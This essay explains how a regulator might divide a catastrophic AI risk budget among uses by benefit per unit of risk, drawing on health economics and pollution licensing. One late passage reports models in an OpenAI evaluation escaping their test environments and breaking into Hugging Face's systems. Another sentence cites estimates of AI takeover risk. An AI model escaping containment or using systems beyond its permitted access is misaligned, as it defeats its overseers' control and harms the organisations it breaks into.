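# Allocating catastrophic AI risk to the uses with the highest benefit per unit of risk

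## What does it mean to spend a catastrophic risk budget?

Some of the abilities that let advanced AI systems help a laboratory design a vaccine can also help a hostile group design a pathogen. Safety researchers also worry about cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and about systems that escape human control. Nobody knows how to eliminate these dangers while keeping the systems in use, so a society that wants the benefits accepts some chance of disaster, openly or by default. If it sets an upper limit on that chance, the risk added by one company's product leaves less for everyone else's. Someone then has to decide which companies and applications may add risk. One possible rule is to favour those that yield the most benefit for the risk they add.

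### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the probability, over a stated period, of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. A figure for it means little unless the reader knows which harm and which period it covers.

Definitions of catastrophic harm vary widely. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* reports that researchers surveying 272 AI experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The AI company Anthropic has been offering lawmakers a draft bill with a far lower threshold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* reports that the bill would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in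 damage.

The period over which the risk is measured matters just as much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the danger from AI as a monthly hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

A risk budget is the maximum total catastrophic risk that a society or regulator is willing to accept from AI over a period, and not all of it has to be used. A risk allowance is the part of the budget that goes to one developer or one use. A use is an application of AI for a stated purpose by stated users, such as vaccine design by licensed laboratories. If the general public used the same model, that would be a different use with a different risk. The unit of risk in the worked examples is a one-in-a-million chance per year of the catastrophe in question.

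Suppose the catastrophe is an AI-assisted attack that kills one million people, and a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that it happens. If one unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance per year, the risk budget is 100 units. The government allows one developer 50 units and a second developer 30, and holds back 20. The first developer allocates 10 of its units to vaccine design by licensed laboratories and 40 to a general-purpose coding assistant. Each unit amounts to one expected death a year, and the whole budget to 100, although an attack would kill a million people at once.

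A budget of 100 units would be very tight if the experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are anywhere near right. They put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 categories of AI risk. Spread evenly, a 10 percent chance over five years is about 21,000 units a year, for a single category. The study notes that many risk-governance frameworks would class such a probability as intolerable. It also concedes that biases may inflate the experts' judgments, and its definition of catastrophe includes purely economic disasters, so the figure does not translate directly into the risk of the million-death attack in the example. Still, a government that believed these experts and adopted the 100-unit budget would have nothing to allocate until developers had cut the risk they already impose.

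### How far the comparison with money holds

Spending risk is only roughly like spending money. A forum post from around 2016, *risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, proposed tradable rights to endanger humanity, modeled on permits to emit carbon dioxide. One commenter objected that probabilities do not add up the way sums of money do. If someone plays Russian roulette seven times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, adding the risks gives a seven-sixths chance of dying, but the true chance is 72 percent. The post's author replied that the discrepancy is negligible when the probabilities are small. This is correct at the scale of the example above, where two independent uses of 10 and 20 units together carry 30 units of risk, minus 0.0002 of a unit. The discrepancy becomes noticeable at 1 percent a month, where adding the risks over twelve months gives 12 percent, compared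 with a true risk of about 11 percent.

The same commenter pointed out that a risk budget replenishes. A person who drives to the cinema on Friday and comes home unharmed has lost nothing, whereas money spent on Friday is gone. The author disagreed and wanted every risk taken to count against the budget permanently, whatever the outcome. In practice, stating the period that the budget covers settles most of this disagreement. An annual budget renews each year as long as the catastrophe has not occurred, but a society that renews 100 units every year for a century should know that it is accepting about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over that century.

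### Two proposals for dividing a budget

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, states the budget idea most directly in the AI literature. It defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems. Ideally, a regulator would express this as probability times severity per unit of time. Until the methods for that exist, the regulator could describe a scenario and cap its probability, for example at no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper's precedent is aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

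Campos and colleagues then treat the tolerance as a budget. Developers may "spend" risk up to the tolerance and divide it among the capabilities they want to build. A developer that concentrates on coding might set aside a larger share of its budget for cyber misuse, because coding skill also helps attackers. Experts should advise on the division, considering each capability's expected benefits, the developer's strategic priorities and the model's purpose.

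The framework makes the spending measurable by pairing two kinds of threshold. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of protection, such as how well the developer guards the model against theft. Once a developer has fixed any two of tolerance, capability and protection, the third follows. A developer that cannot reach the protection its model requires must halt development until it can. In the paper's hypothetical example, a score of 60 percent on Cybench triggers a set level of security, which keeps the yearly chance of a specified economic loss under 1 percent. According to the paper, nobody can yet establish such links with much rigour.

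Benefit is only one of several considerations in this scheme, and "strategic priorities" may mean little more than what the company hopes to sell. In the coding example, the allowance follows from the developer's chosen focus, and nobody compares what the same risk would have yielded in medicine. A capability is also broader than a use, since coding skill serves both hospital software and malware. The tolerance applies to society as a whole, but the framework has no rule for dividing it among developers. If five companies each treated the full tolerance as their own budget, society would bear about five times the risk it had agreed to.

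Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a budget on a much smaller scale, inside a single AI system that is already in operation. They define risk as expected harm over a stated period: multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. They then split the maximum allowable risk B into three parts,

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models),

and have a monitoring program estimate, from the system's inputs and outputs, how much of each part the system is using. When one part runs over, the program intervenes, for instance by closing off a dataset, reducing computing power or substituting a safer model. Each part has to stay within its own limit, which is stricter than keeping the total under B. With limits of 10, 10 and 30, a system whose estimated risks are 2, 5 and 35 is in breach, even though it uses only 42 of the 50 available.

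Banerjee and Raju describe their split as operational. They use it for diagnosis and budgeting, and do not claim that data, hardware and models cause harm independently. Nobody can observe the three component risks directly, so the limits protect people only as far as the estimates are sound. The larger difficulty in deciding who should receive risk is that the split divides risk by its source rather than by the purpose it serves. An allowance for hardware, for example, does not specify whether the hardware is used to develop vaccines or to sell advertising. The organisation must check that the law permits the intended use before it sets any budget, and a prohibited use remains unacceptable even if the budget has room for it.

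This literature measures risk by both probability and expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which looks for common limits across AI companies, also recommends expected harm for risks of misuse. The choice of measure makes no difference when every use threatens the same catastrophe, because doubling the probability doubles the expected harm. It matters when one use might kill a million people and another a hundred million.

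### Size, recipients and purposes

No regulator has set a catastrophic risk budget for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has settled even the simpler question of what failure rates are acceptable in high-risk AI systems. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely on developers to assess severe risks but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes, leave the methods largely undefined. Anthropic's draft bill specifies a size of harm but no acceptable probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no company that states its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

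The nearest thing to a catastrophic risk budget is a proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. As its best guess at the ideal regime, the group recommends a maximum level of risk for AI companies, enforced by independent assessors. The group's example limit, according to Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is a 1 percent existential risk per month for each leading company.

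That proposal helps separate three questions that are often treated together: how large the budget is, who receives it, and for what purposes. A cap per company determines the size of the total budget only if the number of companies is known. If five companies ran at the 1 percent limit all year, and their risks were independent, the chance of an existential catastrophe within the year would be about 45 percent. The cap gives every company the same allowance, regardless of how well the company turns risk into benefit. It also doesn't restrict what the allowance is used for, so a company could use all of it on a product of little value to anyone.

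The size of a risk budget, its recipients and its purposes can vary independently. Two people may agree on a budget of 100 units but disagree about whether one careful laboratory or ten competing ones should hold it. They may agree on the laboratory but disagree about whether it should work on medicines or weapons detection. The size is a judgment about how much danger people are prepared to live with, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through democratically legitimate processes. A rule about benefit per unit of risk mainly determines the purposes. It takes the size as given, and it determines the recipients only to the extent that some developers are better placed to serve the favoured uses.

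### Three rules that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI risk should be "worth it" may mean any of three rules. The first is a pass-or-fail test, which permits a use if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The second is a ranking by benefit-to-risk ratio, in which the regulator divides each use's expected benefit by the catastrophic risk it adds and fills the budget from the top of the list. The third is equal benefit at the margin, in which the regulator adjusts each use's risk allowance until the last unit of risk yields the same benefit in every use that receives an allowance.

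The pass-or-fail test and the ranking can lead to different decisions, as an invented case shows. Suppose again that the catastrophe is the million-death attack, so each unit of risk equals one expected death a year, and that 10 units remain in the budget. Vaccine design by licensed laboratories would use all 10 units and save 500 lives a year. Outbreak forecasting by health agencies would also use 10 units and save 200 lives a year. Both easily pass the test, because each would save far more lives than the 10 expected deaths. But vaccine design saves 50 lives per unit and outbreak forecasting saves 20, so under the ranking, all 10 units go to vaccine design and none to outbreak forecasting.

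The pass-or-fail test could not have produced that choice, because it evaluates each use on its own, without comparing it to other uses of the same risk. It also doesn't limit total risk. If thirty uses as good as outbreak forecasting each needed 10 units, all thirty would pass, and together they would need 300 units when the budget is 100.

Ranking uses by ratio keeps total risk within the ceiling, but it treats each use as a single block. Suppose the first 6 units of risk allotted to vaccine design save 470 lives, while the last 4, which open the system to many more laboratories, save only 30. Suppose outbreak forecasting could save 120 lives with 4 units. A regulator who moves 4 units from vaccines to forecasting gives up 30 lives and gains 120, raising the total from 500 to 590 with no increase in risk. Under the rule of equal benefit at the margin, the regulator keeps making such transfers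 until none of them raises the total. When risk is allotted in amounts this large, the benefits of the last units in each use will be only roughly equal.

"Marginal" can be confusing because it has two meanings in this field. Here it has the economist's meaning, the effect of one more unit. AI developers use "marginal risk" to mean the difference between a model's risk and a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different baselines, including human performance. A model can therefore have a small marginal risk in the developers' sense and still be a poor use of the next unit of a risk budget.

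## Why give risk to the uses with the highest benefit per unit?

### Deriving the rule

Moving 4 units of risk from vaccine design to outbreak forecasting saved more lives at no extra risk. The general rule follows from applying the same kind of transfer to any number of uses.

Let R be the risk budget, in units of risk. Number the uses from 1 to n, and let rᵢ be the risk allowance of use i. Bᵢ(rᵢ) is the benefit that society can expect from use i, over the period of the budget, if the use receives rᵢ units. The regulator's problem is to

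maximise B₁(r₁) + B₂(r₂) + … + Bₙ(rₙ)

subject to r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R,

with no allowance below zero. This formulation assumes that the regulator can measure all benefits on one scale, and that the benefit and risk of each use depend only on its own allowance.

The marginal benefit, Bᵢ′(rᵢ), is the rate at which the benefit of use i grows as its allowance rᵢ increases. It usually falls as the allowance grows (diminishing returns), because a sensible regulator licenses the most careful laboratories and the most valuable projects first.

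Now suppose that a little more risk would yield 5 per unit in medicine and 2 per unit in logistics, and that both already have an allowance. Moving a small amount of risk from logistics to medicine then gains about 3 for each unit moved. As the transfer continues, the marginal benefit falls in medicine and rises in logistics, until the two are equal and there is nothing more to gain. The same argument applies to every pair of uses, so at the optimum there is a single number λ (lambda) such that

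Bᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ for every use that receives some risk, and

Bᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every use that receives none.

This is the equimarginal principle. If returns diminish in every use, any division of the full budget that meets both conditions is the best possible.

The number λ, called the price of risk or the shadow price, is the benefit that one more unit of the risk budget would yield. At the optimum, all active uses have the same marginal benefit, so it hardly matters which of them gets the extra unit. If the budget is large enough that some of it has no beneficial use, λ is zero.

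### A worked example

Suppose a budget of 14 units of risk is divided among three uses. With r units of risk, vaccine design yields a benefit of 3√r, outbreak forecasting 2√r and hospital scheduling √r, where a benefit of 1 means ten lives saved a year. Doubling the benefit of any use takes four times the risk.

The marginal benefits are 3/(2√r), 1/√r and 1/(2√r). Setting each equal to λ gives allowances of 2.25/λ², 1/λ² and 0.25/λ², which add up to 3.5/λ². The total is 14 when λ is 0.5, which makes the allowances 9, 4 and 1.

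| Division of 14 units | Vaccine design | Outbreak forecasting | Hospital scheduling | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal benefit | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Equal split | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 12.96 |
| Everything to the best use | 14 | 0 | 0 | 11.22 |

Under the equal split, a little more risk would add 0.69 in benefit per unit in vaccine design but only 0.23 in hospital scheduling, so moving some risk from scheduling to vaccine design would increase the total benefit. Giving all the risk to vaccine design is worse than the equal split. The fourteenth unit there adds only 0.41, while the first unit given to outbreak forecasting would add 2.

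The average benefit of vaccine design at 14 units is still 0.80 per unit, which looks healthy and conceals how little the last units contribute. A more extreme case makes the danger of averages plainer. Imagine a tool for screening DNA orders that yields a benefit of 5 from its first unit of risk and nothing from any further unit. Its average at one unit is far above that of the other uses at their best allowances, yet a second unit would be wasted on it. (In the main example the averages also come out equal at the optimum, at 1 per unit, but only because the three curves have the same shape.)

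Increasing the total risk from 14 units to 15 raises the best total benefit by 0.49, to about 14.49, which confirms the marginal benefit of 0.5 per unit. A proposed use that offers a constant 0.4 per unit should get no risk, even though it would save four lives for every expected death from the million-death attack, because any risk it received would have to come from uses that yield 0.5.

The rule gains more over an equal split when the uses differ more in the benefit they yield from the same risk. In this example the equal split loses only 7 percent. If vaccine design yielded 10√r and the other two uses √r each, the equal split would lose 31 percent, and giving all the risk to vaccine design would lose about 1 percent.

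A regulator will seldom know these curves exactly, but can approximate them in steps. *Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* describes how health economists do this. They treat each level of a programme's coverage as a separate option and calculate its extra cost and extra health compared with the level below. In the example, the first unit of risk given to vaccine design adds 3.00 units of benefit, the second adds 1.24, the ninth 0.51 and the tenth 0.49. A regulator who accepts the best 14 steps across the three uses again gives them 9, 4 and 1 units of risk.

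### The critical ratio

If every unit of risk in a use yields the same benefit, up to some maximum size, the rule becomes a simple cut-off. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) sets out this cut-off for a government agency choosing among independent projects on a fixed budget. In the paper's numerical example, the agency has 70 units of a resource, and the five candidate projects would need 140 in total.

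| Project | Net benefit | Resource used | Ratio | Share undertaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two-thirds |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none |

The agency works down the list until the resource runs out, two-thirds of the way through project 2. The total benefit is 180. The critical ratio, which separates the projects that go ahead from those that don't, is 2.0. If the resource is catastrophic risk, the list ranks projects by their ratio of benefit to risk.

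Weinstein and Zeckhauser show that the critical ratio is also the shadow price of the resource. An agency with no fixed budget that charged every project 2.0 per unit would accept projects 3 and 4, reject projects 1 and 5, and be indifferent about project 2. A regulator can therefore set either the total amount of risk or its price, and the one it sets determines the other. Both methods select the same projects as long as the regulator knows the benefits and risks.

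Health officials often have a list of funded treatments but no stated limit on what they will pay per unit of health benefit. They can infer a limit from the list. *What next after GDP-based cost-effectiveness thresholds?* recommends finding the least cost-effective treatment that a country's health package already covers and using it as the benchmark for new ones. An AI regulator could similarly find the permitted use with the lowest benefit per unit of risk. If it rejects uses that offer more benefit per unit of risk, its decisions are inconsistent, and it could get more benefit for the same risk by permitting those uses in place of the lowest one.

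A society may also want a separate risk budget for each kind of catastrophe, say one for engineered pandemics and one for attacks on power grids. Weinstein and Zeckhauser's method handles this by giving each limited resource its own price. Suppose the price, measured in benefit, is 0.5 per unit of pandemic risk and 0.2 per unit of grid risk. A coding assistant that adds 2 units of pandemic risk and 10 of grid risk must then yield a benefit of at least 3. A biology tool that adds 5 units of pandemic risk and no grid risk must yield at least 2.5. With two budgets, the regulator needs to know both prices before it can rank uses by a single benefit-to-risk ratio.

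### All-or-nothing projects

Weinstein and Zeckhauser assumed that an agency can undertake any fraction of a project. If it had to undertake each of their five projects fully or not at all, the most benefit it could get from 70 units would be 160 instead of 180. AI projects may well be indivisible, since a company can't release two-thirds of a model's weights.

Ranking by ratio can pick the wrong projects when projects can't be approved in part. Suppose 10 units of risk remain. One project needs 6 units of risk and yields 9 units of benefit, a ratio of 1.5. Two others need 5 units each and yield 7 each, a ratio of 1.4. A regulator who follows the ranking approves the first project, and the 4 units left are too few for either of the others, so the total benefit is 9. Approving the other two instead would use the whole budget and yield 14.

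Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem: packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. Ranking by ratio is the "greedy" way to pack. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* notes that the similar lists health economists use are greedy too. This method can fail badly. With the same 10 units of risk, a project of risk 1 and benefit 2 outranks one of risk 10 and benefit 10, and approving the small project leaves too few units for the large one.

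However, the loss can't exceed the benefit of the first project on the list that doesn't fit, because adding that whole project would bring the total benefit to at least what the regulator could achieve if projects were divisible. In the example with 10 units, that limit is 7 and the actual loss is 5. Ranking by ratio is therefore nearly right when every project is small compared with the budget, and unreliable when a few large projects take up most of it. It would be unreliable for a budget shared by a handful of frontier AI models, but with so few projects a regulator can compare every combination instead. Even ten projects can be combined in only 1,024 ways.

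*Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* also describes an alternative by Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni, who would adopt a new treatment only after finding existing ones that together free enough money and produce less health. This rule prevents swaps that reduce total health, but a regulator who considers proposals one at a time can still miss improvements. In the 10-unit example, each of the two 5-unit projects would displace a project worth 9 and add only 7, so the regulator would reject both unless it considered them as a pair.

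### When concentration is better

The equimarginal principle depends on diminishing returns. Suppose two laboratories each produce a benefit of r²/10 from r units of risk, so that every unit yields more than the one before. With 10 units to divide, giving 5 to each laboratory equalises their marginal benefits at 1 per unit and produces a total benefit of 5. Giving all 10 to either laboratory produces 10. Equalising marginal benefits here gives the lowest total benefit of any way to divide the 10 units.

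Increasing returns are plausible for AI if much of the danger comes from a model merely existing, for instance because someone may steal it. Suppose building a powerful model adds 8 units of risk, whatever its developer does with it, and each use adds 1 unit and yields a benefit of 6. With a risk budget of 20 units, one developer could build a model and support 12 uses, for a total benefit of 72. Two developers would use 16 units just to build their models, leaving enough for 4 uses with a total benefit of 24.

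This reason for concentrating the risk budget disappears if building the model adds almost no risk and the danger comes from how people use it. Concentration also does little good if a single developer can't serve 12 different uses well. Whether one careful laboratory or ten should hold the budget can therefore depend on how the risk arises.

A regulator can handle increasing returns by combining steps. Suppose a use yields a benefit of 1 from its first 5 units of risk and 9 from its next 5. The second step requires the first, so the regulator should list them as one step with a benefit of 10 for 10 units of risk.

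### Pollution licences

Work on pollution control produced a closely related result at about the same time. A regulator caps the pollution in an area and wants firms to meet the cap as cheaply as possible. A firm's cost of cutting pollution is the benefit it would keep by continuing to pollute, so minimising total cost under a cap is the same kind of problem as maximising benefit under a risk budget. *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, explains that total cost is lowest when the last unit of pollution removed costs the same at every firm.

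Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, studied how a market might reach that point. He was responding to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had shown that markets in pollution could work in principle if each combination of polluter, victim and harm had its own market. Arrow was pessimistic because each of these markets would have only one buyer and one seller, so nothing would force them to trade at a competitive price.

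Montgomery's licences instead cover the concentration of a pollutant at a given place. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg, 1983) restates his proof. If the authority issues licences up to the permitted concentration at each place, and firms minimise their costs in a competitive market, licence prices equal the shadow prices of the limits. The firms then meet the limits at the lowest total cost, whoever held the licences at the start. The authority doesn't need to know any firm's cost of cutting pollution. It is harder to say whether trading or auctions could do the same for AI risk.

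An AI regulator should also define allowances in units of risk. An allowance stated in computing power would count a pathogen-design model and a weather model of the same size equally. Pollution licences can have the same problem. A tonne of smoke does more harm upwind of a city than downwind, so trading tonnes one for one can shift pollution to where it does the most damage. Montgomery avoided this by defining licences by the concentration of pollution where it arrives.

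The cap also doesn't have to be the ideal one. Baumol and Oates (1971) proposed that regulators choose "somewhat arbitrary standards" of environmental quality, because nobody could measure the damage well enough to find the ideal level. They proved that a single charge per unit of pollution can still achieve the chosen reduction at the lowest cost. Similarly, a government that is unsure whether its risk budget should be 50 units or 100 can give either amount to the uses with the highest benefit per unit.

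### What misallocation can cost

The derivation shows that ignoring ratios wastes part of a budget, but not how much is likely to be wasted. A famous attempt to measure this waste concerns health and safety in the United States, where the limited resource is money. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures, ranging from vaccinations to controls on toxic chemicals.

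Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then took the 185 measures for which they had national figures. They asked experts what share of the intended population each measure reached, and compared existing spending with the best use of the same money. Tengs summarised the results in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the NCPA, a think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life if it had been spent on the most cost-effective measures. Tengs and Graham estimated that this would have saved about 60,000 more lives a year.

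The existing spending averaged a reasonable-looking figure of roughly $37,000 per year of life saved, but the cost varied widely between programs. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved and reached only 80 percent of them, while controls on radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to the screening would add 192 years of life. At $5.4 million per year of life, the cut to the controls would lose about three days.

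Tengs also compared several ways of setting priorities, using ten of the measures and a fixed $210 million. The existing pattern of funding saved 7,645 years of life. Giving priority to the measures that reached the most people saved 8,999, and giving priority to the most cost-effective saved 9,325. Ranking by cost-effectiveness was certain to save the most years because programmes could receive partial funding, but it saved less than 4 percent more than ranking by the number of people reached. This suggests that a crude rule can sometimes capture most of the gain.

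The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, raised serious objections to the headline figure. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of those. Yet Tengs said the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. The calculation therefore treated at least 59 measures that no agency had ever required as if somebody were already paying for them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts she and Graham had interviewed, some firms might have adopted such controls anyway. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would adopt such expensive measures for so little benefit to themselves.

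If Heinzerling is right, some of the money that Tengs and Graham moved to better programmes did not exist, and their estimate of the gain is too high. The published study doesn't list which measures they counted as implemented, so readers can't tell how much too high. Heinzerling also found that the study included some measures several times, such as the phosphorus-plant controls, which appeared five times. She found that it left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems too, which makes environmental measures in particular look less worthwhile than they are.

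The claim that the same money could save twice as many years of life is therefore doubtful. The wide differences in cost-effectiveness have broader support. Graham and Vaupel's *Value of a Life* (1981) had already found large differences in cost per life saved among 57 programmes, and Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* reports very large differences in health, education and climate policy. We don't know whether AI uses differ as much in benefit per unit of catastrophic risk. If they do, dividing a risk budget without comparing them could be very wasteful.

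### Why some of the budget may go unused

A shadow price depends on the size of the budget and on the available uses. Society can also have a minimum benefit for which it would willingly accept one more unit of risk. If good uses are scarce or the budget is generous, the shadow price falls below that minimum, and the last uses admitted aren't worth their risk.

Suppose that in the worked example society wants a benefit of at least 1, or ten lives saved, for each unit of risk. The regulator should then expand each use only until its marginal benefit falls to 1. This allows 2.25 units of risk for vaccine design, 1 for outbreak forecasting and 0.25 for hospital scheduling. The total benefit is 7 for 3.5 units of risk, which is 3.5 more than the minimum society requires. If the regulator uses all 14 units, the benefit is 14, which only equals the minimum, so society gains nothing compared with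 forbidding all three uses.

The remaining 10.5 units should therefore stay unused until a better use appears. The regulator should reject a new use that yields 0.6 per unit, even though it would fit within the ceiling, because each unit would leave society 0.4 worse off.

Tengs makes the equivalent point about money. If society spent the full $21.4 billion as well as possible, the last measure funded would cost about $600,000 per year of life saved. A society that values a year of life at $100,000 should stop well before that point. By her figures, it would spend less and still save more years of life than the existing pattern of spending did.

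The cut-off is always the higher of society's own price and the shadow price, so when society's own price is lower, the shadow price applies. At an own price of 0.25, the three uses together could justify 56 units of risk, but the ceiling is 14, so the regulator must reject anything that yields less than 0.5 per unit. A persistent gap between the two prices is a reason to reconsider the size of the budget.

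The benefit society requires per unit of risk also has a minimum, set by the expected harm from that unit. For the million-death attack, a use that saves less than one life per unit of risk does more harm than good, however much of the risk budget is left.

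## Does the rule still hold when the risk is a catastrophe?

The derivation of the rule treated risk like any other scarce resource, assuming that the risks of separate uses add up to the total and that the benefit and risk of each use depend only on its own allowance. Both assumptions can fail when the risk is of a catastrophe. Most of these failures change how a regulator should count risk, but not the principle of equal marginal benefit.

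### Adding up risks

Adding the risks of separate uses overstates the total, but barely when the risks are tiny. If ten independent uses each carry a 1 percent chance per year of the million-death attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 9.6 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent that adding gives.

Real AI risks may be larger still. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, mentions 10 or 20 percent a year as the kind of takeover risk its author expects AI companies to impose. If five companies each imposed an independent 20 percent risk, the total would be 67 percent, but adding the five risks would give 100 percent. A regulator who wants to keep adding risks can first convert each probability p to −ln(1 − p). If the risks are independent, the converted values can be added without error. A risk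 of 20 percent then counts as 22.3 percent, and a risk of one in a million hardly changes.

Dependence between uses can cause much larger errors. If ten uses rely on the same safeguard and one trick defeats it everywhere, they may all fail together, so risks that add up to 10 percent could really amount to a total close to 1 percent. Adding can also underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous. If one use helps people design biological molecules and another automates laboratory orders, each could look harmless in its own evaluation, but an attacker with access to both could do what neither allows alone. A budget that only adds limits, as Banerjee and Raju do for data, hardware and models, has no separate entry for a danger that arises only when uses are combined.

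Large benefits can't simply be added together either. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two future disasters that would each halve consumption. Under their assumptions, society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to avert one disaster but only 60 percent to avert both, because each sacrifice makes the next one hurt more. If averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best by paying for just one. With more than two disasters, the best set of projects may not consist of those with the highest ratios of benefit to cost.

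Their reasoning also covers projects that make society richer, so it applies to AI. Ranking by benefit per unit of risk is still sound for projects that are small relative to the economy, such as vaccine tools and scheduling software, unless there are so many of them that their combined effect is large. It is unsafe for choosing among a few AI programmes that would each transform the economy. For those, the regulator should again compare combinations of programmes.

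### When the catastrophe ends everything else

An attack that kills a million people leaves most of society standing, and the other uses of AI go on producing benefits. Human extinction would end those too. Let P be the probability of extinction over the period of the budget, and let W be the value of everything that society has apart from the uses in question. The regulator should then maximise

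(1 − P)(W + B₁(r₁) + … + Bₙ(rₙ)).

For small risks, P is close to r₁ + … + rₙ, with each allowance now written as a probability. A slightly larger allowance for use i adds benefit at the rate (1 − P)Bᵢ′(rᵢ), because society enjoys the benefit only if it survives. It also puts everything in the second bracket at greater risk. At the optimum the gain and the loss are equal, so

Bᵢ′(rᵢ) = (W + B₁ + … + Bₙ) / (1 − P) for every use that receives some risk.

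The right-hand side is the same for every use, so the equimarginal principle still holds. However, the marginal benefit required per unit of risk is now the whole value at stake divided by the probability of survival, which is usually near 1. As before, a ceiling on total risk can raise this threshold but never lower it.

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, even counting only those alive today. A one-in-a-million chance of it per year means 8,000 expected deaths, compared with one for the million-death attack. In the earlier worked example, vaccine design received 9 units of risk and saved 90 lives a year. If those were units of extinction risk, saving the 90 lives would cause 72,000 expected deaths, and the best allowance for vaccine design would be a few millionths of a unit.

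For a catastrophe between these extremes, which destroys a fraction d of everything of value, the price of risk is roughly d times the value at stake. The million-death attack kills about one person in 8,000, which is why its price was one life per unit.

Under the survival model, the regulator also can no longer judge uses separately. Suppose that everything society values is worth 90, and that a new use would add 0.95 at a 1 percent risk of losing everything. The use is barely worth allowing, because it raises the expected value to 0.99 × 90.95, or 90.04. Now suppose that a harmless use has already raised the total to 100. The same new use would reduce the expected value to 99.94, so the regulator should refuse it. As society gains more from safe uses of AI, it has more to lose, so a risky use has to add more to be worth allowing.

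The formula slightly undervalues benefits that arrive quickly, because a year of good health before the catastrophe still has value. This error matters little if most of what society values lies in the future.

### Risk that belongs to no single use

When much of the danger comes from a model's existence, scoring its uses separately can be misleading. Suppose training a model adds 8 units of risk, and each of four uses adds another 0.5 and yields 3 units of benefit. Each use then yields 6 units of benefit per unit of risk it adds, but the whole programme yields 12 units of benefit for 10 units of risk, or 1.2 per unit. If a unit of risk is worth taking only for at least 2 units of benefit, a regulator who considers the uses one by one will approve all four, although the programme as a whole isn't worth its risk.

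An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to beneficial use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

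The right score also depends on when the regulator decides. Before training, refusing the programme avoids all 10 units of risk, so its score is 1.2 per unit. Suppose that 5 of the 8 units come from the training run and 3 from keeping the model afterwards. Once training is over, deleting the model and forgoing its uses would avoid only the remaining 5 units, so the score rises to 2.4 and the programme passes a threshold of 2. A developer who trains first and applies for permission later can therefore get approval for a programme that should never have started. To prevent this, the regulator has to judge the expected uses before training begins.

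It might seem simpler to divide the 8 units among the four uses and rank them as before. Banks have a similar problem when they divide one pool of capital among trading desks whose risks don't add up to the bank's total. They have several ways of doing it, and three of them give these results for the AI programme:

| Method | Share per use | Sum of shares | Benefit per unit of share |
|---|---|---|---|
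| Incremental | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Euler | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley | 2.5 | 10 | 1.2 |

A use's incremental share is the total risk with that use minus the total risk without it. No use's share includes the 8 units of training risk, because removing any one use would leave them in place. A regulator who relied on these shares could fit 50 such programmes into a budget of 100 units, although society would bear 500 units of risk.

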